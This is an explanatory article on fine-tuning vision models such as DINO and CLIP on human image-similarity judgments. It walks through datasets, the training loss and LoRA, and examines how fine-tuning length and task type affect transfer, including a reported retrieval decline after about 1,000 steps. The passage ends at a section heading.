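# Overfitting to Human Perceptual Judgments: How Fine-Tuning Length Affects Transfer in Vision Models

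## How is a vision model fine-tuned on human similarity judgments?

Perceptual fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained vision network on people's judgments of which pictures look more alike. The training changes the network's internal representation of images until distances between images agree with those judgments. Researchers first did this to get a better measure of image similarity. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the fine-tuned network also performs better on tasks with no obvious link to similarity judgments, such as counting objects or estimating depth. It often does, but it gets worse at some tasks. When the team varied the length of training, a gain in image retrieval began to shrink after about 1,000 weight updates.

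### Backbones and their features

A backbone is a pretrained network whose internal features other systems reuse. Most backbones in this literature are Vision Transformers, which cut an image into a grid of small patches, convert each patch into a list of numbers (a token) and pass the tokens through a stack of layers that mix information between them. In addition to the patch tokens, there is a token labelled CLS that ends up summarizing the whole image. Its final list of numbers is the image's feature vector, which has 768 entries in the base-size version of DINO and 512 in CLIP, two widely used backbones.

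Nobody designed the individual entries in an image's vector, and most have no meaning that a person could name. A vector is informative only through its closeness to the vectors of other images, which is why Sundaram and colleagues describe a representation as a similarity structure.

Backbones learn this structure in different ways. DINO learns from images without labels or captions. Its training pushes the network towards the same output for different crops of an image, which favours features that change little with framing. DINOv2 is a later model in the same family, trained on a larger dataset. CLIP learns from captioned images. Its training moves each image's vector closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. OpenCLIP is an open-source implementation of CLIP. SynCLR learns from computer-generated images.

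Pretraining doesn't use human comparisons of images, yet Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that features from pretrained networks predicted human similarity judgments better than standard image-comparison formulas did. This held across architectures and kinds of training, though untrained networks did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggested that perceptual similarity is a by-product of learning to predict important structure in the world. If so, perceptual fine-tuning starts with features that mostly match human judgments and corrects the remaining differences.

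### How researchers measure transfer

Downstream transfer is how well a backbone's features work for tasks it was not fine-tuned on. To measure it, researchers usually freeze the backbone's weights and add a readout, which is a simple method for turning feature vectors into answers.

The simplest readout is nearest-neighbour search. On DeepFashion2, a benchmark of clothing photographs, Sundaram and colleagues compared each of 10,990 consumer photographs with a gallery of 21,438 images and counted how often a picture of the matching garment ranked first, in the top three or in the top five. In their counting tests, they estimated the number of objects in a query image from the numbers in its nearest neighbours. They tested classification on the nineteen datasets of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) by training a linear classifier on the frozen vectors, with one weight per vector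 entry and class. In a few-shot test, they used the backbone only to find the three labelled examples nearest to a query image, and a separate vision-language model, OpenFlamingo, classified the query with those examples in its prompt. For depth estimation and for segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, they trained a single linear layer on the patch tokens.

The readout affects what a score can measure. Nearest-neighbour search uses the distances between vectors directly, so any training that rearranges those distances directly affects its results. A linear classifier learns its own weighting of the vectors' entries, so it can recover information that contributes little to the overall distance, as long as that information is still linearly decodable.

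### Three sets of judgments

People find it difficult to give consistent similarity scores to pairs of images, as *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) points out, and comparisons capture their perception more reliably. Researchers therefore show people triplets of images and ask which of two is closer to a reference, or which of the three is the odd one out. Either answer ranks one pair above another in similarity, without requiring everyone to use a scale in the same way.

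Zhang and colleagues built the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset, BAPPS, around low-level distortions. They used patches of only 64 by 64 pixels so that the content of the picture would have little influence on people's judgments. They distorted each patch in two ways and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, slight warping, compression and the artefacts that neural networks leave in images. The workers made about 484,000 judgments, taking about three seconds for each.

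In the THINGS dataset, each image in a triplet shows a different kind of object, for instance an airplane, an elephant and a football, and people pick the odd one out. Their choices depend mostly on what the objects are, and much less on how the photographs look. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) puts the dataset's size at 4.7 million judgments, one per triplet.

To cover the range in between, Fu and colleagues made their own dataset, NIGHTS (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity). They prompted Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with "An image of a" followed by a category name from the labels of well-known image datasets. Three images from the same prompt made a triplet, with one as the reference and the other two as variations. Since all three show the same sort of thing, they differ in pose, viewpoint, layout, colour, shape or the number of objects.

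Fu and colleagues started with 100,000 triplets and ran ten rounds of voting, dropping a triplet as soon as one valid vote disagreed with the others. They also included check questions in which one of the two options was the reference image itself, and discarded every answer from the roughly one-fifth of participants who got any of these wrong. This left 20,019 triplets, with about seven unanimous votes each. Collecting all the votes cost less than $5,000.

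Fu and colleagues kept only triplets with unanimous votes because they wanted judgments that are instinctive and that everyone shares. When people compare two images with a reference, they can choose which aspect of similarity to attend to, and Zhang and colleagues had already worried about the subjectivity this brings in. As a check, Fu and colleagues ran a second kind of test on part of the data, in which they flashed images for half a second and asked whether two of them were identical. Similarity measures that agreed well with people on the first test also agreed well on the second, which supports the idea that the votes reflect perception more than deliberate choice. The filter removed four out of five of the original triplets, including every one on which people visibly disagreed, so NIGHTS has very clean labels but no information about close calls.

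### The loss, step by step

A triplet in the training data has a reference image x, two variations x₀ and x₁, and a label y, which is 0 if people judged x₀ closer to the reference and 1 if they judged x₁ closer. The backbone f turns each image into a feature vector. Cosine distance then measures how far apart two vectors point:

d(x, x₀) = 1 − f(x)·f(x₀) / (|f(x)| |f(x₀)|)

The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they stand at right angles. Their lengths play no part. The next quantity is the difference between the two distances from the reference:

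Δd = d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)

If Δd is positive, x₁ is the closer image as far as the features go. To compare this with the human answer, the label changes form: ȳ is −1 where y is 0, and +1 where y is 1. The product Δd·ȳ is then positive exactly when features and people agree, and its size gives the gap by which they agree. The hinge loss asks for a gap of at least m, the margin:

loss = max(0, m − Δd·ȳ), with m = 0.05

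Suppose people judged the second image closer, and the distances are 0.30 for the first image and 0.28 for the second. Then Δd is 0.02 and the loss is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. The order is already correct, and the loss is above zero only because the gap is smaller than the 0.05 margin. The update will reduce the smaller distance and increase the larger one. If people had chosen the first image, the same distances would give a loss of 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

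If the distances are instead 0.34 and 0.27, the gap is 0.07, which is more than the margin, so the loss is zero. The gradient, which tells the optimiser in which direction to shift the weights, is also zero. This triplet therefore contributes nothing to the update, and won't contribute to later ones unless changes to the weights bring its gap below 0.05. As the fit improves, more triplets reach zero loss, and the updates come increasingly from those that the features still get wrong or get right by less than the margin.

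The loss constrains only the difference between two distances. Distances of 0.84 and 0.77 give the same loss as 0.34 and 0.27. It has no term that compares images from different triplets or keeps the features near their pretrained values. Because all the images in a NIGHTS triplet come from one category, the loss doesn't directly penalize features that fail to separate categories. Only a good starting point, restrictions on which weights can change, and stopping training early enough can preserve the rest of the feature space.

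Most of this training acts on the CLS token (or, in CLIP, the final image embedding), which represents the whole image. For segmentation and depth, which need information about each location, Sundaram and colleagues averaged the patch tokens, appended the average to the CLS token and applied the same hinge loss to the combined vector. The human label still refers to the whole image, but the gradient now reaches the patch tokens directly.

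### Changing few weights

A base-size Vision Transformer has around 86 million weights, and NIGHTS has fewer than 16,000 triplets for training. Fu and colleagues therefore looked for ways to avoid training the whole network. One was to freeze the backbone and train an MLP head, a small network with one hidden layer, on its features. The other was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method first used with large language models.

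LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. The layer then computes with W + s·BA, where s is a fixed scaling factor, and training adjusts only B and A. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. At rank 16, B is 768 by 16 and A is 16 by 768, so together they have 24,576 trainable entries, about 4% as many. LoRA usually corrects only some of a network's matrices, so the trainable share of the whole network is even smaller. Fu and colleagues trained about 0.67% of each model's parameters. They reported better results with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and LoRA clearly outperformed the MLP head in every experiment.

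The table shows human alignment on the NIGHTS test set, which is the share of held-out triplets where the image choice based on the model's features matches the human choice. Guessing would give 50%. LPIPS, the standard learned measure developed from BAPPS, reaches 70.7%.

| Backbone | Before fine-tuning | With MLP head | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.1% | 87.3% | 93.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6% | 89.9% | 95.5% |
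| DINO | 90.1% | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| All three combined | 90.8% | 93.4% | 96.2% |

The last row is DreamSim, the similarity measure that Fu and colleagues built. It joins the feature vectors of the three backbones into one vector of 1,792 numbers per image, and the backbones are tuned together. Five training runs with different random seeds scored between 95.1% and 96.3%, so differences of half a point in this table mean little. The jump from the first column to the last is much larger than that spread.

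Training only a small share of the weights limits the kinds of change that training can make, but a correction inside many layers still affects the feature vector of every image, including images quite unlike those in NIGHTS. Fu and colleagues saw a sign of this when they tested the tuned models on the other two datasets. Agreement with people rose on BAPPS for nearly every model and fell on THINGS. They suggest this is because people look at appearance before category when they judge quickly. The result also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the NIGHTS triplets vary appearance within a category, so a network tuned on them gets better at judging appearance and somewhat worse at judging relations between categories.

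### From similarity measure to second pretraining stage

DreamSim is still used for its original purpose. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tests whether three similarity measures rate two crops of one real texture as more similar than a real crop and a synthetic one. DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS, an older measure.

Sundaram and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DreamSim, used the same training for a different purpose, to improve the backbone's features for other tasks. They train the backbone on NIGHTS after ordinary pretraining and before any downstream task, and call this a "second pretraining stage". *Beginning with You* (2025) instead uses the judgments in the first stage of training. It trains the vision half of a CLIP model on NIGHTS for 32 epochs (passes through the whole training set), with the same kind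 of hinge loss.

This change of purpose affects how long to train the model. If the goal is a similarity measure, training can continue for as long as agreement with unseen human judgments keeps rising, because that agreement is the goal. Someone who wants general features has to consider abilities that the NIGHTS triplets don't measure.

### The recipe, and what 1,000 steps amount to

Sundaram and colleagues used LoRA with rank 16, the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0003, a margin of 0.05 and batches of 16 triplets. They trained every model for 8 epochs and kept the checkpoint (saved weights) with the lowest loss on validation triplets. This guards against ordinary overfitting, in which the fit to the training judgments improves while accuracy on unseen judgments falls. It doesn't detect whether the features get worse for counting or classification while the model still predicts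 similarity judgments well, because the validation triplets test only those judgments.

Their training set had 13,900 triplets. Fu and colleagues list 15,941 in the training portion of NIGHTS but say they discard triplets with five or fewer votes, which probably explains the difference. Counts for the test portion differ by a similar proportion. *DiffSim* (2024) uses 2,120 test triplets, while *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (2024) lists 1,824, which is 14% fewer, compared with 13% fewer in the training portion.

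A training step is one update of the weights from one batch. With 13,900 triplets in batches of 16, an epoch takes about 869 steps, and the full 8 epochs take about 6,950. After 1,000 steps, or roughly 1.15 epochs, the network has trained on every triplet once and on about 15% of them a second time. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may come from well before the end of the full run.

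Step counts are comparable between studies only if the batch size is the same. Fu and colleagues tuned their single backbones in batches of 512, so 1,000 steps would mean about 37 passes through the same 13,900 triplets. For the combined DreamSim model, they used batches of 16, as Sundaram and colleagues later did. They chose six epochs, or more than 5,000 steps, based on results on the validation set.

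## What happened when the number of fine-tuning steps was varied?

Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned models on NIGHTS for increasing numbers of steps and tested retrieval on DeepFashion2, the clothing benchmark. Performance rose sharply with a small amount of training and trended down after more than 1,000 steps, but it always stayed above that of the model before fine-tuning. The experiment is reported in one paragraph and one plot in the paper's appendix, so the result leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

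### The retrieval test and its scores

For each of the 10,990 consumer photographs, Sundaram and colleagues rank all 21,438 gallery images by cosine similarity. Top-1 recall is the percentage of photographs for which the right garment ranks first, and top-5 recall is the percentage for which it ranks in the first five. The two pictures of a garment can differ in lighting, background and pose, so good features have to identify it despite those changes.

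The test relies on distances between features, with no trained classifier, so it is sensitive to any effects of perceptual fine-tuning, good or bad.

The paper's main retrieval results, included here for scale, compare each original backbone with one fine-tuned version of it. All figures are percentages.

| Backbone | Top-1 before | Top-1 after | Top-5 before | Top-5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
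| DINO | 8.02 | 11.69 | 14.44 | 20.84 |
| DINOv2 | 5.95 | 9.03 | 9.98 | 16.30 |
| CLIP | 4.59 | 8.62 | 8.23 | 15.60 |
| OpenCLIP | 14.88 | 16.85 | 27.36 | 28.64 |
| SynCLR | 4.88 | 8.35 | 9.02 | 14.86 |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | 13.54 | 23.39 | 23.54 | 37.20 |

For DINO, the top-1 gain of 3.67 points means that the first result was the right garment for about 400 more of the 10,990 photographs. The tuned model's first result was still wrong for nearly nine in ten. Gains ranged from about 2 points for OpenCLIP to nearly 10 for the combined model, so a curve measured on one backbone may not predict another's well.

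Sundaram and colleagues also tried two convolutional networks, which process images with small sliding filters, and trained only an MLP head on top of each. ConvNeXt's score rose from 2.12% to 2.81%. ResNet50's stayed at 0.018%, or two photographs out of 10,990, and they accept that its scores are too low to support a conclusion.

### The step experiment

The experiment extended an earlier comparison of training datasets. In that comparison, Sundaram and colleagues tested whether NIGHTS improved the features because of what its judgments capture, or whether any extra training on triplets would have done the same. They used the same training settings on four sets of 13,900 triplets: NIGHTS, random samples from BAPPS and THINGS, and a set they built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. For each ImageNet triplet, they picked two random images from one category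 and one from another, then labelled the first two as the more similar pair without using human judgments of similarity.

On DeepFashion2, fine-tuning on NIGHTS improved retrieval the most. Fine-tuning on THINGS made it worse, and BAPPS and ImageNet changed it very little. Sundaram and colleagues then varied the number of fine-tuning steps for all four datasets, and NIGHTS did better than the other three throughout training.

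This counts against the idea that the early rise came from training on triplets of any kind, since the ImageNet triplets should then have produced a similar gain. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human judgments, because the four datasets differ in their images as well as their labels. Training on the NIGHTS images with different labels would have separated the two.

Sundaram and colleagues write that the decline starts at 1,000 steps, but they don't give recall values in the text for the peak or the end of the curve. They also don't specify whether the curve shows top-1, top-3 or top-5 recall. The backbone is probably DINO, which they name for the neighbouring plot comparing the same datasets on classification, but they don't state it for this one.

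They also don't describe how the other three curves change over training. If retrieval also got steadily worse with more training on BAPPS or ImageNet, the decline on NIGHTS might come from prolonged fine-tuning in general and have little to do with the content of the judgments.

Under the paper's recipe, 1,000 steps is just over one pass through the training triplets, so the best amount of training for this test was small, perhaps a single pass. Training for longer removed only part of the early gain, so within the range tested, even the models trained for too long were better at retrieval than the model with no fine-tuning.

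### How much the curve can support

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a small amount of alignment helps but that "overfitting may harm performance", and they also say "may" when they list the paper's limitations. The harm is a drop from the best performance reached during fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model never performed worse than the original.

The experiment does not establish that the model was overfitting in the ordinary sense. That would require its accuracy on unseen human judgments at the same numbers of steps, which Sundaram and colleagues do not report in the text. If that accuracy also fell after 1,000 steps, the model was overfitting in the ordinary sense. If it held steady or kept rising while retrieval declined, the problem was over-specialisation. Sundaram and colleagues describe the experiment as varying the strength of alignment, by which they mean the training loss,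 but training loss would normally fall in both cases and so can't be used to distinguish them.

The decline was also observed on only one downstream task, clothing retrieval. For counting, depth estimation and the other tasks, the paper compares the original model with a single fine-tuned checkpoint. Those results show whether fine-tuning helped overall, but not how performance changed during training. Counting might peak much earlier than clothing retrieval, or it might still be improving at the end of the run.

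It is also hard to judge how much of the decline could be noise. Sundaram and colleagues state in the paper's checklist that they provide 95% confidence intervals across five seeds, but they describe intervals in detail only for the few-shot test with a vision-language model, where each of five trials used 1,000 randomly sampled queries. The retrieval table has no error bars, and they mention neither error bars nor repeated training runs in the text on the step experiment.

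With 10,990 photographs and a recall of about 12%, the choice of photographs alone would produce a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 percentage points either way, if each photograph counts as independent. Comparing two models on the same photographs usually reduces this error. Variation between training runs, which this estimate leaves out, could be larger. A steady downward trend over several step counts would be more convincing than a difference between two, but if all the points came from one training run, they would share whatever was unusual about that run. The text doesn't make clear whether Sundaram and colleagues trained a separate model for each length or saved one model at intervals.

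The turning point also depends on the training settings. Sundaram and colleagues mention no schedule for lowering the learning rate during training. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradients, so its updates don't automatically shrink as the gradients do. If the learning rate was constant, late steps could still have moved the weights a long way, and a falling rate might have delayed the decline or made it shallower. The figure of 1,000 steps is therefore a poor guide for other training settings.

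### Why the best validation score may pick the wrong checkpoint

For the main results, Sundaram and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, regardless of its retrieval performance. This rule picks the best checkpoint for retrieval only if validation loss reaches its minimum near the retrieval peak. If validation loss fell until step 4,000 but retrieval peaked at step 1,000, for example, the rule would keep the model from step 4,000 even though the earlier one would be better at finding clothes. The validation results would not show this.

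Sundaram and colleagues don't report the steps at which they took their checkpoints, so it isn't clear whether the decline affected their own results. DINO's top-1 recall of 11.69% could have been measured near the peak or well into the decline. If it was measured during the decline, a shorter run would have scored higher than the main table shows. Either way, the table would still show that fine-tuning helps retrieval, but the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may not be the best one for transfer.

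The released models don't resolve the question. Sundaram and colleagues' project page directs readers who want to try the human-aligned models to the DreamSim models. In the notes accompanying the DreamSim code, Fu and colleagues report each model's agreement with people on NIGHTS, but no training step or epoch.

An unofficial copy of a July 2024 code update from ssundaram21 (2024), the GitHub account that hosts the later paper's code, gives a little more detail. Its sample settings use 8 epochs for a single backbone and 6 for the combined model. It also lists new versions of the published models, whose agreement with human judgments on the NIGHTS validation set ranges from 95.0% for CLIP to 96.9% for the combined model. This update also gives no step or epoch for the published weights, and users can choose between models only by their agreement with human judgments.

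In the same update, ssundaram21 raised LoRA's alpha constant from 16 to 32 in the sample settings for a single backbone. The usual implementation of LoRA multiplies its correction by alpha divided by the rank, so this change raises the factor from 1 to 2. The paper lists an alpha of 0.5 at rank 16, which gives a factor of about 0.03. With the same learned matrices, a factor of 2 makes the correction 64 times as large as the paper's setting does. Someone who runs the released code for 1,000 steps may therefore change the model by a very different amount from someone who follows the paper's appendix.

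Users who train their own model can compare different training lengths, because the training script can load LoRA weights saved for a chosen epoch. But these saves are too far apart to find the peak precisely, since the first two epochs end at about steps 869 and 1,738, one on each side of the reported turning point. Finding the peak would require saving the weights about every hundred steps and running the retrieval test on each version.

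### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment in 2025 or 2026. The closest work, *Beginning with You*, trains a model on NIGHTS for a fixed 32 epochs before the main training on 15 million captioned images. For comparison, Hu, Zhao and their co-authors also fine-tune an ordinary CLIP model on NIGHTS for 8 epochs after its main training. They don't describe trying other lengths for either model.

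After the main training, their model that had first trained on NIGHTS for 32 epochs classified 18.9% of ImageNet test images correctly without any training on that task, compared with 15.1% for a model that began the main training from random weights. This is consistent with the decline that Sundaram and colleagues found, because the encoder had no pretrained features to lose when it started on NIGHTS, and it could later learn from the captioned images what it hadn't learned from the triplets.

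The work shows that training on NIGHTS takes little compute. The full 32 epochs took about half an hour on six A100 GPUs, or roughly three GPU-hours. That run updated a whole encoder that takes smaller inputs than DINO, so the time would not be exactly the same for DINO, but most research groups should be able to repeat the step experiment with several seeds and backbones.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) tests how the length of a Vision Transformer's ordinary training affects its agreement with human ratings in TID2013, a database of distorted images. Models trained more times on each image agreed less with the ratings, and the effect was strongest in the largest models, which had 24 layers. The study used human judgments only for testing, so its result can't confirm that too much training on such judgments makes retrieval worse.

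## Which tasks gain and which lose after perceptual fine-tuning?

Most of the backbones that Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned on NIGHTS got better at counting, segmentation, depth estimation and retrieval, but worse at recognizing what is in an ordinary photograph. They compared only finished models, so their results don't show how these gains and losses change with the length of fine-tuning.

### Counting objects

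Sundaram and colleagues tested counting on three datasets. Clevr-Count has computer-rendered scenes with up to ten simple shapes. FSC147 has photographs of many kinds of object, and CARPK has aerial views of car parks. Some images in FSC147 and CARPK contain tens or hundreds of objects, far more than the NIGHTS images.

Across six backbones, three datasets and two error measures, the tuned model had the lower error in 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception is DINO on FSC147, where the root-mean-square error rose from 118.7 to 119.3. Sundaram and colleagues give the correct count in their text, but in the table caption they claim a gain in every pair.

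The gains vary a lot in size. DINOv2's average error on FSC147 fell 22%, from 57.5 objects to 44.9, which is still a large error. On CARPK, CLIP's error fell from 52.5 to 52.3 and DINOv2's from 52.4 to 52.1, changes that could easily be noise. The gains on Clevr-Count are more convincing, with average errors falling by between 7% and 29%. The two convolutional networks also improved there.

Sundaram and colleagues found these gains somewhat surprising, because the human labels describe whole images and counting requires attention to separate objects. They attribute the gains to the fact that the images in many NIGHTS triplets differ in the number of objects. If people judge a picture of three apples to be more similar to another picture of three than to a picture of five, the labels contain information about number without anyone having counted.

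### Choosing examples for a vision-language model

OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model, also classified more images correctly when the tuned backbones retrieved the labelled examples for its prompt. Sundaram and colleagues tested this on four VTAB datasets: retinal scans graded for diabetic disease, frames from a 3D game environment (DMLab), house numbers, and drawings of simple shapes whose horizontal position the model has to give. The result held with IDEFICS2, a newer model with 8 billion parameters.

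None of the four datasets involves identifying the kind of everyday category, such as a flower species or a dog breed, on which the tuned backbones do badly in other tests. We therefore don't know whether the backbones would also pick worse examples for those categories.

### Segmentation and depth

For tasks that require a prediction for every pixel, Sundaram and colleagues tuned only DINO and DINOv2, using the version of the loss that includes the patch tokens. The tuned models did better in 16 of 20 segmentation comparisons and 27 of 36 depth comparisons. Across both tasks, DINO improved in 27 of 28 comparisons, but DINOv2 improved in only 16 of 28.

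DINO's largest segmentation gain was on ADE20k, a dataset of varied scenes. Its mean intersection over union, which measures how much the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, rose from 0.342 to 0.391. Its one loss was on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, where relative depth error rose from 3.517 to 3.759. Sundaram and colleagues overlook this loss when they write that DINO improved on every depth metric. An average error of more than three times the true depth suggests that a few pixels with very small depths dominate the figure. On the same dataset, the share of pixels whose estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth rose from 41.5% to 44.5%.

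After fine-tuning, DINOv2 did worse on five of the six NYUv2 metrics, although the paper's text lists NYUv2 among the datasets where performance rose. In segmentation, its overlap score fell from 0.686 to 0.635 on Pascal VOC and also fell on ADE20k and Cityscapes.

Pretraining data may be a confound here, as Sundaram and colleagues point out for the segmentation datasets. DINOv2's pretraining data included Pascal VOC, ADE20k, Cityscapes, NYUv2 and SUN-RGBD. A backbone's features may already suit images like those in its pretraining data, and tuning on other images may then make the features less suited to them.

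Prior exposure to a dataset during pretraining may explain some of DINOv2's losses. In segmentation, DINOv2 improved in only two of six comparisons on datasets from its pretraining, but in all four on COCO and DAVIS2017, which Sundaram and colleagues don't list among its pretraining data. Prior exposure can't be a general rule for where performance drops, though, because DINOv2 improved on all six depth metrics for SUN-RGBD, which was also in its pretraining data.

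### Classifying natural photographs

VTAB groups its nineteen datasets into natural, specialised and structured ones. Sundaram and colleagues found clear losses on the seven natural datasets, which are mostly collections of everyday photographs. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier before and after tuning, in per cent. The classifier has to identify the species of a flower in Flowers102, the breed of a cat or dog in Pets, and the type of scene in SUN397. The last column is the average over all seven.

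| Backbone | Flowers102 | Pets | SUN397 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 96.7 → 93.2 | 93.1 → 91.0 | 74.8 → 69.7 | 84.6 → 82.0 |
| DINOv2 | 99.7 → 97.9 | 95.9 → 89.7 | 81.9 → 77.0 | 86.6 → 84.6 |
| CLIP | 95.5 → 93.4 | 87.6 → 85.5 | 80.6 → 78.1 | 82.5 → 82.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 97.0 → 93.5 | 90.4 → 83.7 | 82.3 → 76.6 | 86.3 → 82.0 |
| SynCLR | 98.8 → 95.9 | 92.9 → 90.5 | 81.4 → 75.7 | 82.8 → 82.2 |
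| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | 98.8 → 96.4 | 94.4 → 91.9 | 83.9 → 82.5 | 89.4 → 88.1 |

Accuracy fell for all six backbones on these three datasets, and also on CIFAR-100 (small pictures of objects and animals) and DTD (textures), for a total of 30 drops in 30 comparisons. The scores have no error bars, but noise alone is very unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. Some of the drops look small only because the original scores were high. On Pets, for example, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 89.7%, so its error rate rose from 4.1% to 10.3%, or about two and a half times as many mistakes.

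Accuracy on Caltech101, whose object categories are clearly distinct, changed little and improved slightly for CLIP and DINOv2. The main exception to the losses is SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. Five of the six backbones improved on it, and SynCLR rose from 56.2% to 70.9%. This gain offsets most of SynCLR's losses in the seven-dataset average. On the other six datasets, its average fell from 87.2% to 84.1% after fine-tuning.

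In the preprint's abstract, Sundaram and colleagues listed the gains and wrote that performance was "widely preserved on other tasks", but did not mention any losses. In the published abstract, they kept a sentence about preserved performance but added that natural classification got worse. They had already disclosed this problem in the preprint's introduction.

### Specialised and structured images

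Tuning made little difference on the four specialised datasets, which contain medical and satellite images. It produced 12 gains, 11 losses and one tie, and no loss was larger than 2.2 points. The only large change was OpenCLIP's rise from 83.3% to 92.6% on Resisc45, a satellite dataset. Every other original backbone scored at least 92.7% there, so the 83.3% may be a misprint.

The eight structured datasets test position, orientation, distance or number, and the results were mixed, with some very large changes. All six backbones improved by between 13 and 22 points at locating a shape in dSprites, a set of simple drawings, and they also got better at judging the shape's orientation. On sNORB, a set of photographs of toys, all six got better at judging the camera's horizontal angle, but four got worse at judging its elevation. Sundaram and colleagues describe sNORB as improving across backbones,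 which is true only of the horizontal angle.

Most backbones got worse at two other tasks that involve distance, so the improvement in depth estimation doesn't carry over to every such task. Five of the six lost accuracy at judging the distance to a vehicle in road photographs from KITTI, with SynCLR falling from 76.9% to 63.6%, and five of six lost accuracy on the DMLab game frames. However, the backbones in the depth tests had also been trained on patch tokens, while those in the VTAB tests, which include KITTI and DMLab, were tuned only through the vector for the whole image.

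### Why Clevr-Count gives opposite answers

On Clevr-Count, the average error with nearest-neighbour search fell for all six backbones after perceptual fine-tuning. But the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen features fell for five of the six, with SynCLR dropping from 90.9% to 81.7%.

Sundaram and colleagues attribute this to how the answers are scored. If there are ten objects, classification accuracy counts an estimate of nine as just as wrong as an estimate of three, while average error is lower for the closer estimate. Tuning could therefore make mistakes smaller but more frequent.

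The readout is another possible cause. If tuning moves images with similar counts closer together, it directly helps nearest-neighbour search. A linear classifier has less to gain from this, and it does worse if tuning discards some of the detail the classifier used.

The results for DMLab and the retinal scans support this second explanation. A linear classifier mostly did worse on both after tuning, yet nearest-neighbour search with the tuned backbones found more useful examples for the vision-language models. These are all classification tasks, so credit for near misses can't explain the difference. The comparison is still an imperfect test, because a vision-language model is a very different classifier from a linear one. Reporting nearest-neighbour accuracy on Clevr-Count alongside the average error would distinguish the two explanations directly.

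The readout can't fully explain which tasks gain and which lose, because the segmentation and depth tests used linear layers and mostly showed gains, and linear classifiers also improved on dSprites. Still, a gain in image search is weak evidence that a classifier trained on the same features will improve.

### Four training sets of the same size

Sundaram and colleagues compared fine-tuning on NIGHTS with fine-tuning on BAPPS, THINGS and ImageNet triplets. In both counting and clothing retrieval, NIGHTS improved performance most, THINGS reduced it, and BAPPS and ImageNet made little difference. NIGHTS also gave the best results in segmentation and depth estimation, where the other datasets often left DINO worse than before tuning.

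The ranking changed for classification. On the VTAB subset the team used for this comparison, the original DINO did best on everything except sNORB, where the NIGHTS-tuned version did best. Tuning on BAPPS or ImageNet often preserved more of the original accuracy than tuning on NIGHTS. NIGHTS therefore produced both larger gains and larger losses than BAPPS and ImageNet, and its classification losses can't be explained solely by training on 13,900 triplets of any kind.

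The poor results from fine-tuning on THINGS are harder to interpret. THINGS has only one answer per triplet, so its labels are noisier than the unanimous ones in NIGHTS. The sample was also only about 0.3% of the full dataset, and the training settings were the same as for NIGHTS. A larger or cleaner sample, or gentler training, might have hurt performance less.

### Do mid-level judgments explain the pattern?

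Sundaram and colleagues suggest that the level of the judgments determines which tasks gain. NIGHTS falls between the low-level distortions of BAPPS and the high-level meanings of THINGS, and many vision tasks depend on the mid-level properties it covers, such as pose, layout and number of objects. The same hypothesis could explain the losses. Flowers of different species can look very similar, and a model that learns to place similar-looking images together may become worse at telling them apart.

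The gains in counting, position and orientation fit this account, as does the small change on Caltech101, where the categories rarely look alike. The drop in performance on distance judgments in KITTI and DMLab doesn't fit, since models are supposed to learn scene layout, among other things, from NIGHTS.

Whether the losses fall mainly on look-alike categories depends on how we measure them. In percentage points, the largest average loss over the six backbones was on SUN397, at 4.2 points, compared with 3.7 on Pets and 2.7 on Flowers102. SUN397 covers scene types, which do not obviously differ only in fine detail. But Flowers102 did much worse relative to its original number of errors, which at least doubled for five of the six backbones, while errors on SUN397 never rose by more than a third. The hypothesis can explain the damage to flowers, but the losses on scenes and textures suggest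 that the features also lost information about broader categories.

Every Vision Transformer backbone improved at clothing retrieval, even though the task requires picking one garment from thousands, many of them nearly identical. If fine-tuning on NIGHTS simply blurred the differences between similar-looking things, retrieval should have suffered as well. Garments may differ in colours and shapes that NIGHTS emphasizes, while species and breeds differ in details that it doesn't. The readout could also be responsible, because the clothing test uses distances and the flower test uses a linear classifier. Running nearest-neighbour search on Flowers102 and Pets would help decide between these explanations.

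Sundaram and colleagues also propose that classification accuracy may not measure what people attend to when they judge similarity. This could apply to counts and distances, where some wrong answers are closer than others. It can't explain the losses on flowers or pets, where the predicted species is either right or wrong.

A study of how easily people can interpret a model's features offers some indirect evidence that the level of the judgments matters. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to point to where a feature would respond in a new image. Across six models, people did better with models that agreed more with THINGS judgments (a rank correlation of 0.84), but their performance had no significant relationship with agreement with NIGHTS. None of the models had been tuned on NIGHTS, and six is a very small sample. The study suggests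 that agreement with NIGHTS and agreement with THINGS are different properties of a model, which must be true for the hypothesis to hold, but it doesn't show whether training on either one improves transfer.

### Matching images to captions

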